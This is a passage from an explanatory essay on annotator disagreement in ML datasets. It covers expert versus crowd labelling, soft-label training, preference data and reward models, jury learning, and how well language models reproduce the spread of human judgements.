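One label per item can be enough to rank two models, because label errors usually lower both models' scores. It is a poor basis for an absolute score, since even a flawless model would lose points wherever the labels are wrong.

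### Whether experts label better

The essay's fifth myth is that experts are better. Aroyo and Welty had medical experts and crowd workers label relations in medical sentences, with 30 workers per sentence. The crowd's labels included 91% of the experts' labels. The experts agreed with one another on only 30% of the sentences, and on those the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95% of the time.

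The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a label counts as covered if even one worker ticked it. If each worker had a 10% chance of choosing a given label, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 30 would choose it. The 95% is better evidence because it concerns the crowd's leading answer. But the sentences on which experts agree are probably the easy ones, and the figure excludes the other 70%.

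The essay also gives each group's accuracy on 12 relations. The crowd averages 0.81 and the experts 0.79, but one relation produces that result, so the averages are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that expertise adds nothing.

| | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 relations | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| "Associated with" | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| The other 11 relations | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The experts did better on seven of the 12 relations, although on two of them the lead was a single point. "Associated with" is the vaguest relation on the list, covering signs and symptoms that often appear together. Perhaps the experts preferred a more specific relation where they knew one. The experts also scored higher in two further rows, labelled "rank" (0.98 to 0.73) and "top" (1.00 to 0.74). The essay doesn't explain these rows or give the standard the researchers used to judge accuracy. These figures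 can't support the conclusion that experts are no better.

The essay's argument about the kind of mistake experts make is more convincing. One sentence said that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. The experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew it to be true, but the sentence says only that there is a relationship. Crowd workers read it literally and marked no relation. The literal reading is the better label for a system learning how writers express causes, though the expert's label would do no harm in a database of medical facts. Whether expertise helps therefore depends partly on the codebook's instructions.

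Experts disagree with each other in other fields too. Sheng and colleagues quote a description of a dataset in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses, possibly because they had trained at different sites. A project that hires only one expert per item can't distinguish that expert's habits from their knowledge.

The choice between an expert and a crowd depends partly on cost, because a crowd can be better value even when each member is less accurate than the expert. If nine independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. They can therefore match an expert who is right 90% of the time, and they are better value if each costs less than a ninth as much. In the earlier experiment on medical sentences, 15 crowd workers together matched one medical student for a third of the price.

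Mixing experts with less accurate annotators can waste the expert's advantage. Sheng and colleagues calculate that if three people are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, so the project would do better to use the best person alone. With accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the vote reaches 90.2%, barely better than the best person alone. Majority voting helps most when the annotators are about equally accurate.

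A crowd can't replace experts on an item that most lay people would get wrong, such as one with a drug name they misunderstand, because voting then adds errors.

### Why group membership predicts so little

Annotators may judge offence or safety differently because of who they are. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings of such differences. Sap and colleagues found that white annotators were on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic, and Goyal and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others did. But the paper also cites a study that found no significant difference between men and women on four labelling tasks.

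If groups differ, knowing an annotator's group should help predict that person's labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States. Their basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added a layer for all members of each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they trained a version with annotators assigned to groups at random.

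The group layers made no significant difference for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. On women's labels, for example, the average F1 (out of 100) was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with it, and 62.41 with random groups. Orlikowski and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average.

The make-up of the annotator pool can decide the gold label even when knowing an annotator's group is nearly useless for predicting how that person will label an item. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another, equally large, would call a comment toxic. Knowing an annotator's group lets you predict their label correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% without it, and the difference between the groups accounts for 1% of the variance in the labels. Yet a large enough panel from the first group would vote that the comment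 is toxic, and one from the second would vote that it isn't.

The experiment is also a narrow test of group information, because the basic model already had at least 20 labels from each annotator and could learn any effect of age or gender from those. Group membership might still help with a new annotator whose labels were not in the training data. The researchers also expect it to matter more when the texts attack the groups being studied, and they did not test combinations such as gender and education.

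Later work with larger models supports this. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings, but that training on each person's earlier labels improved the predictions by a relatively large margin.

Projects still have good reason to recruit a varied pool, but one annotator from each group is too few to represent it. Even DICES, with 123 raters, is small for comparing groups. If its raters were divided into four groups of about 30, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 13 percentage points on a conversation that split raters evenly, so a real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Averaging over many conversations helps only partly, because the same 30 people in each group rated all of them.

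### When annotators pass the work to a language model

Extra annotators are worth paying for only if each adds their own judgement. A crowd worker who pastes the item into a language model and submits its answer doesn't do this, and several workers who use the same model may all submit the same answer.

Suppose three in ten workers did so on the parachute item, where readers divide evenly, and the model always answered "entailment". The other seven would still split evenly, so the expected result would be 65% entailment and 35% neutral. Hiring 100 workers instead of 15 would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Dawid and Skene's method would make the problem worse by giving these workers extra weight for agreeing with one another. Easy check items would not expose them either, since a capable model gets those right.

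How much harm this does depends on what the labels are for. If they are supposed to apply a codebook, recent comparisons between models and crowds suggest that the model may do so better than the worker would have. The main loss in that case is the independent checks that the project paid for but did not get. If the labels are supposed to record what people think of a comment or a chatbot's answer, each label from a model replaces an opinion the project was meant to collect.

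## Whether keeping the disagreement changes training and evaluation

A project that has paid for several labels per item can reduce them to one gold label or keep them all. If it keeps them, its developers have to train and score their models differently.

### Training on a split vote

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty (or loss) that grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. With a soft label, the penalty is an average over everyone's votes:

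$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$, and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. On the parachute item's original five votes, three for entailment and two for neutral, the loss is $-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of entailment. With the gold label, the loss is $-\ln q$.

| Model's probability of entailment | Loss with the gold label | Loss with the soft label |
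|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The soft-label loss is lowest, at 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the model gives entailment a probability of 0.6. The gold-label loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training on it pushes the model towards certainty about an item people disagreed about.

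The soft-label loss is also the average of five ordinary losses, one per vote. A developer can get the same effect by showing the model the item five times, each time with a different annotator's label.

Models trained on gold labels can still learn some uncertainty, because similar items often have different majority labels. Suppose a dataset contains many items that split readers 60–40. A majority vote of five readers will choose the more popular label on 68% of them, and a model that can't tell the items apart will learn a probability of 0.68 for that label instead of 0.60. Soft labels add less in such cases.

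An early test on images found small gains in accuracy and larger gains in how well the networks' confidence matched the facts. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per photograph, of 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat and truck. They trained eight kinds of neural network on them, once with the original single labels and once with the distribution of human judgements for each photograph. The table gives averages over the eight, with the loss measured against single labels.

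| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, distributions | Loss, single labels | Loss, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Less similar images, such as zebras to classify as horses | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The loss fell by more than the error rate because the networks trained on distributions were much less confident when they were wrong. Peterson and colleagues also report that these networks were more robust to images altered to cause errors.

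Soft labels can also come from mixup, an automatic method that blends pairs of images and their labels. A VGG network trained on human label distributions had a lower loss than one trained with mixup when predicting other human distributions (0.34 against 0.47). Mixup did slightly better at predicting CIFAR-10's original labels (0.20 against 0.21), but the human labels did better on a set of newly collected photographs (0.49 against 0.56).

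The experiment also compared training on the same photographs, and the label distributions required about 50 judgements per photograph. It doesn't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy more judgements or more photographs. Work by Khetan and colleagues on single labels suggests that more photographs are often better.

A soft label records how many annotators dissented but not who they were. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept each annotator's labels separate by training a model with a shared representation of the text and one output per annotator. On seven yes-or-no tasks, this model performed as well as or better than one trained on aggregated labels. Its uncertainty also followed human disagreement more closely than conventional estimates did.

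### The 2025 shared task

Researchers have since compared such methods in an open competition called Learning With Disagreements. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both.

For irony and inference, the organisers scored predicted distributions by Manhattan distance, the sum of differences in label shares that Pandita and colleagues call total variation. For ratings on a scale, they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so predicting a 4 when everyone chose 5 gives a smaller error than predicting a 1. For individual annotators, they used the share of wrong labels or, on a scale, the average distance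 from the person's real rating as a fraction of the scale's range.

The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common answer from the training data. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Distributions: best | Distributions: baseline | Individuals: best | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
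| Irony, nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference (the VariErr items) | 500 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner in both tasks, was a large language model whose prompt included as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit. Its developers found that these labels improved its predictions a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. A team with a smaller model found that nationality and ethnicity helped. The three best systems all first predicted each annotator's labels, then added them up to get the label distribution.

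The largest gains came on the two datasets where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their labels. The leading systems on those datasets used the explanations, which most projects do not collect. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, the winner got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

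These comparisons are weak evidence for keeping disagreement, because almost any trained model should beat a baseline that ignores the text. The organisers did not include a model trained on gold labels, so the results can't separate the benefit of the extra labels from the benefit of any training. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, whereas a deployed system would mostly have to make predictions for people whose labels were not in its training data.

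### The highest score a model can reach

Disagreement also limits how well a model can score. On an item with a 3–2 split, no single answer can match a randomly drawn annotator more than 60% of the time. For a whole dataset of $N$ items, the highest possible accuracy against randomly drawn annotators is the average share of the most popular label:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_k p_i(k)$$

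If five annotators agree on half the items and split 3–2 on the rest, a model that gives one answer per item can match at most 80% of their individual labels, although it could still score 100% against the majority labels. This limit doesn't apply to a model that is told whose label to predict, since it can give different answers for different annotators.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, recomputed classifiers' scores against individual annotators. They didn't want to penalise a classifier for annotators' slips, so they estimated each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. If someone departs from their primary label with probability $p$, two of their answers to the same question will differ with probability

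$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

The toxicity dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit contains many comments that the same annotator labelled twice. Among comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, these repeat labels contradicted each other 29.1% of the time, which implies a slip rate $p$ of 0.176. Correcting a 60–40 vote for slips at that rate gives (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65, or about 65–35.

Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. It would get a perfect score in an ordinary evaluation.

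| Task | Score against individuals' primary labels |
|---|---|
| Whether a comment is toxic | AUC 0.734 |
| Whether an article is credible | Accuracy 62.6% |
| How adult a web page's content is | Accuracy 79.5% |
| What a CIFAR-10 photograph shows | Accuracy 91.1% |
| Which sense a word has | Accuracy 99.7% |

A toxicity classifier had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual annotators' labels. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier's recall, the share of toxic labels it identified, fell from 0.827 against majority labels to 0.499 against individual labels.

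The researchers treat the imaginary classifier's results as the highest possible scores. They are for accuracy, but not for AUC, which depends on ranking. A classifier that placed a comment with a 6–4 vote below a unanimously toxic one would rank comments better than one that answered "yes" to both. The toxicity task may therefore leave more room for improvement than 0.734 suggests, though the large drop still means many people would object to the classifier's decisions.

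Estimating a ceiling from a few labels per item is also unreliable. If an item divides the whole population evenly between two labels, three annotators will all agree by chance a quarter of the time and otherwise split 2–1, so the most popular label's average share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. The project would calculate a ceiling of 75% when the true ceiling is 50%.

Entropy, which measures how evenly votes are spread, has a similar bias. An even two-way split has an entropy of 1 bit, but estimates from three votes average only 0.69 bits. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the standard approximation for $n$ annotators and $K$ labels in effective use:

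$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

With three annotators and five to ten plausible emotions, the error is about one to two bits.

Inoshita compared several correction methods for estimating how many of a classifier's errors are unavoidable because humans disagree. The test data was GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral" by about 3.4 annotators each on average. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a typical classifier failed to match a randomly drawn annotator's label 38.8% of the time. Estimates of the unavoidable share of those errors ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the method. A share above 100% is impossible, which suggests that the correction overshot or that test labels had leaked into training. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. A developer could therefore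 conclude from the same data that the classifier had nearly reached its limit or that it had plenty of room to improve.

### Errors on split and unanimous comments

Scoring a model against majority labels can also hide what kinds of errors it makes. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, three per dialect, labelled 6,731 YouTube comments as sexist or not. They disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. Carelessness probably explains little of this, because the annotators got 98.3% of the hidden check items right and repeated their earlier label on 93.4% of the comments they saw again.

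The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models that they trained on the majority labels. These models were wrong on 30–45% of the split comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. But on every split comment, one of the three annotators is in the minority, so a randomly chosen annotator would also be "wrong" on a third of them. The errors on unanimous comments are better evidence of a fault in the model.

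GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and the better of the smaller models scored 0.771, but they made different mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, often on religious advice about modesty. For example, it labelled a comment calling the hijab an obligation for Muslim women as sexist, though all three Egyptian annotators had labelled it not sexist. The smaller models more often missed sexism. They missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with 3–11% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A moderation team would want to know about this difference before choosing a model, but could not see it from the macro-F1 scores.

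Bazaid and Zubiaga also trained the smaller models on label distributions and on individual annotators' labels, which provides the comparison missing from the shared task. The table averages the two models' results over the three dialects.

| Training labels | Macro-F1 (higher is better) | Manhattan distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.751 | 0.508 |
| Label distribution | 0.751 | 0.486 |
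| Each annotator's label | 0.755 | 0.470 |

Keeping the disagreement made almost no difference to predictions of the majority label. It brought the predicted distributions slightly closer to the real ones, but the improvement was statistically clear in only four of 16 comparisons. Models trained on soft labels generally matched the annotators better on split comments and worse on unanimous ones, as would happen if they had become less certain about everything.

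The models were also poor at predicting which comments would divide people. Ranking comments by each model's uncertainty separated split from unanimous comments with a best AUC of 0.672, while a simple model that only counts words reached up to 0.600. A platform could not rely on these models to find contested comments for human moderators to review.

### Preferences between chatbot answers

Disagreement has wider effects in preference data, because developers use people's choices between chatbot answers to train assistants for many others. According to Xu and colleagues, major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair of answers or publish a single consensus label.

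Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' labels for the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five each). Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

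The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
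| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Xu and colleagues' figure of less than a quarter for pure error comes from this study. The last row is a poor measure of annotation error because it covers the chatbot's mistakes, which annotators may miss or judge more or less serious. The researchers also inferred the causes without asking the annotators, so if someone clicked the wrong button on a pair with one long and one short answer, they could have attributed the disagreement to length. The results still make it plausible that most of the disagreement comes from taste and unclear requests.

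Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during training. The common Bradley-Terry method gives each answer a single reward $r$ and models the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the right difference in reward is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If people split evenly, the two rewards should be equal. They should also be equal if nobody cares which answer they get, so one number per answer can't distinguish indifference from strong, opposing preferences.

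Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs of answers that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's vote. An assistant trained with such a model gets a similar reward for an answer that satisfies one side of a divided public as for an answer nearly everyone likes.

Zhang and colleagues instead gave each answer a reward with a mean and a variance, so the difference between two rewards follows a bell curve. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. Suppose answers A and B have the same mean reward. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.2, the model predicts that 99% of people will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that only 13% will call it a tie, while 31% will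 strongly prefer A and another 31% will strongly prefer B.

On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices (66.4% against 66.3%). Its AUC for distinguishing strongly divisive pairs from pairs with high agreement was 0.615, compared with 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, for the Bradley-Terry model. Keeping the disagreement therefore added some information without reducing accuracy, but an AUC of 0.615 is still too low for a developer to depend on.

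Language models that judge other models' answers also tend to pick a winner where people disagree. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner for 73.8% of divisive pairs and 73.1% of high-agreement pairs. When one answer complied with a contested request and the other refused, it preferred compliance 68% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability, because a developer may have good reasons to consistently refuse or ask for clarification. Removing them makes sense for a test of mathematics or coding, but a test of how an assistant handles contested requests needs them.

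### When a system has to give one answer

Many systems must make a single decision even if their developers keep every label. For example, a platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. Gordon and colleagues point out that even a model that predicts the label distribution perfectly could make decisions that many users reject.

A predicted distribution can nevertheless improve the decision when one mistake is worse than another. If a platform considers leaving up a toxic comment four times as harmful as removing a harmless one, it should remove a comment once the chance that it is toxic exceeds 20%. If the platform treats the share of people who call a comment toxic as that chance, a majority label is of little use, because it is the same for a comment that 40% of people find toxic as for one that nobody does. The benefit depends on predicting these shares accurately, and the Arabic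 study found only small improvements in that accuracy.

Another objection is that preserving variation requires more money and computing, as Xu and colleagues concede. A project that needs only the majority answer has little reason to pay for extra labels, because they changed macro-F1 so little in the Arabic study. The case for preserving variation is stronger in preference data and content moderation, where decisions also affect the people who disagree with them.

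In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) argue that developers should choose openly whose views decide the answer. Majority voting makes that choice implicitly. In jury learning, a model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would label an example. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system samples annotators who fit it and predicts their verdict. A jury on online abuse might give more seats to women and Black people, who are frequent targets of it.

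Suppose one group makes up 20% of an annotator pool, and 80% of its members call a comment toxic, compared with 35% of everyone else. Across the whole pool, 44% call the comment toxic, so a majority vote leaves it up. If a jury reserves half its seats for that group, the expected share rises to 57.5%, enough to remove the comment. In a field test, the juries that practitioners designed changed 14% of the classifications.

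That figure measures how much the choice of jury matters. It can't show that the new decisions were better, because people disagree about the standard for judging them. The advantage is that others can see the developer's choice and object to it, as they can with a written codebook.

Jury learning also requires good predictions of individual annotators, which proved difficult in the shared task when hundreds of people had each labelled a small part of the data. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that models predict dissenters less well than other annotators, so the errors may not cancel out across a jury. If the model predicts answers for dissenters that are too close to the majority's, giving dissenters more seats will change the verdict less often than it would with real jurors.

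## Whether language models reproduce the range of human answers

A jury system or a soft label requires an estimate of how people divide on each item, and measuring that split accurately takes about 100 labels per item. A language model can estimate the split at almost no cost. Whether the estimate is good enough depends partly on how the project will use it.

### Three abilities that need separate tests

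A model can predict the majority label, flag the items that divide people, or match the distribution of their labels, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. In this invented example, people and three models judge whether three comments are toxic.

| | Share answering "toxic" on comments 1, 2 and 3 | Majority labels right | Finds the most divisive comment | Average distance from people |
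|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95%, 60%, 10% | | | |
| Model A | 100%, 100%, 0% | 3 of 3 | No | 18 points |
| Model B | 5%, 40%, 90% | 0 of 3 | Yes | 63 points |
| Model C | 80%, 80%, 25% | 3 of 3 | No | 17 points |

Model A would get a perfect score in an ordinary evaluation, although its output does not indicate that comment 2 is contested. Model B mislabels every comment but would send the right one to a human moderator. Model C comes closest to the human shares, yet it ranks the wrong comment as the most divisive.

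Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use one measure for flagging and another for matching. If a share $p_i$ of people answer yes on item $i$, the variance of their answers is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest when they split evenly. With $\hat p_i$ as the model's estimate of that share, the two measures are

$$\text{variance correlation} = \text{corr}\big(p_i(1-p_i),\ \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\big), \qquad \text{distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

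The paper calls the second measure distributional alignment. Lower values are better.

### Asking for the split or sampling answers

To get a distribution from a model, researchers can ask for it directly, for example by asking what share of annotators would call a comment hateful, or they can ask for a label many times and count the answers.

A model's answers to the same question can differ because it assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives label $k$ a probability $q_k$, the chance of drawing it at temperature $T$ is proportional to $q_k^{1/T}$. If a model gives "entailment" a probability of 80% and "neutral" 20%, then 80% of its answers will be "entailment" at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.7, 99% at 0.3 and 100% at 0. Whoever runs the model can therefore change how much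 its answers vary, but this has no effect on how much human readers disagree about the sentence.

As with ChatGPT's repeated runs, sampling one model many times is more like asking one person repeatedly than polling a crowd. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as samples accumulate, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer. The vote's accuracy then equals the share of items on which that answer is correct, and more samples don't improve it.

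Ni and colleagues compared asking for the split with sampling in 120 pairs of otherwise identical experiments. Asking for the split gave a better variance correlation in 95% of the pairs and a smaller distance in 92.5%. Sampling predicted the majority label better in most pairs. The wording of the prompts partly explains these results, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label. A model that always predicted the majority label correctly would give it all ten times and appear to predict unanimity.

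### Tests on hate speech, preferences and emotion

Ni and colleagues tested language models in 60 settings on five datasets. One dataset covered hate speech, one covered preferences between chatbot answers, and three asked whether a text expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The settings combined five model sizes, two ways of getting a distribution of answers, prompts with and without worked examples, and three kinds of reasoning. In the first two kinds, conventional chat models either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The third used reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

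On items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models came closer to the human distribution than conventional models in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of comparisons. The table shows the distance from the human distribution on the divisive items, averaged over the five datasets, for prompts without worked examples. It also includes two small models that the researchers trained on human label distributions, and a rule that always answers "50%".

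| Method | Average distance on divisive items |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on human labels | 0.156 |
| Always answering "50%" | at most 0.167 |
| DeBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.175 |
| Conventional models, step by step | 0.211 |
| Reasoning models | 0.246 |
| Conventional models, answering at once | 0.260 |

The rule can't be off by more than 0.167 because the minority share on these items is always between a third and a half. The rule has an unfair advantage, since the models were not told that the items were divisive. But recognising divisive items is part of the ability being tested, and the language models often failed to do it. Thinking before answering improved the conventional models' results in the table, which suggests that it is not the problem in itself.

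Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases where a reasoning model and a conventional one gave different answers. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's answer relied on the codebook and on the assumption that all annotators would apply it the same way, while the conventional model's answer took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage this pattern. However, only the largest of the five reasoning models was trained that way, and the four smaller ones learned from its written answers.

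Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, sampled 2,000 texts from each of two emotion datasets and collected 40 answers per text from each of four models, ten at each of four temperatures. This gave 640,000 answers. For GoEmotions, which has 28 labels, they measured the gap between the human and model distributions by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no label. They also measured whether the models' answers varied more on texts where people's labels varied more.

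| Model | Divergence from people (lower is better) | Correlation with the spread of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's answers closer to people's, but GPT-5.4-mini's divergence fell only from 0.575 to 0.554. The models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude and love, and worst on emotions that readers must infer, such as approval and realization. Three of the four models labelled too many texts as disapproval and too few as neutral. Statistical corrections based on human labels reduced the divergence by at most 14%.

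These scores exaggerate the models' failure because only three to five people labelled each GoEmotions text. Suppose four emotions are equally popular for a text and three annotators each choose one. A model that predicted the exact shares would still have an average divergence of 0.27 from those three labels. RoBERTa's 0.299 may therefore be close to the best possible score on such texts. RoBERTa also had the advantage of learning this dataset's labelling patterns. The texts on which all annotators agreed provide better evidence against the language models. On those texts, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, while the language models' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

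Small panels affect the first study too. If 20% of all people dissent on an item, five annotators will split 4–1 or 5–0 most of the time, but about a fifth of the time they will split 3–2 and the item will look highly divisive. A model that correctly predicted 20% dissent would then score worse. Both studies also used models that were small or have since been overtaken. Newer models may do better, though Ni and colleagues found that larger models improved more reliably at predicting the majority label than at matching the distribution on divisive items.

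### How many people an estimate is worth

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, tested how accurately language models estimate a group's judgments. They used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of a group, such as women, had labeled toxic or not, and asked models what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. A single answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from group members, and more accurate than the guess of one person asked to predict the group's view.

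A model can match a few human labelers because small samples are imprecise. When 60% of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four members' labels is typically off by about 24 percentage points, so a model with an error that large does as well as they do. Such a model is useful for a project that can afford only three labels per item, but it would be much less accurate than a panel of 100.

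Amin and colleagues also found that explicit reasoning could make the estimates worse. They attribute this to the model drifting into applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react, much as Ni and colleagues observed. Asking the same model repeatedly improved the estimates only modestly.

Polling many different models does not help much more. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) collected one label per item from each of 32 models on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI. This dataset has 100 human labels per item, which avoids the problem of small human panels. They compared the models' label distribution with that of a few people drawn at random.

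| Task | Number of people with the same error as 32 models | Projected number for unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Inference, SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 3.4 | 3.7 |

On a separate set of 1,000 comments, 32 models combined were as accurate as 1.5 people at estimating how many readers would find a comment toxic. Li and colleagues found that a constant bias towards certain labels accounted for at most 11% of the error on the ChaosNLI tasks. Most of the error varied from item to item, so one fixed correction could not remove it.

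### Why ten models can count as two

Redundancy works when annotators make different mistakes. If each of $n$ annotators is right with probability $p$ and the average correlation between their errors is $r$, the variance of the share who are right is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. With independent errors, $r$ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With correlated errors it never falls below $p(1-p)r$. The number of independent annotators who would give the same variance is the number of effective votes:

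$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 have 10/5.5, or about 1.8, effective votes. A thousand such models would have just under 2, because the number of effective votes can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the one chosen by most of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators.

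| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Inference, SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain vote, at 70.7%. The method can give too much weight to models that share errors, as it can to an annotator who copies another.

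People's errors are correlated too, because some items mislead many readers. Kohli simulated panels of ten people from the ChaosNLI labels and estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes per panel, about twice as many as for the models. It is therefore fairer to compare the models with this human range than with ten independent votes.

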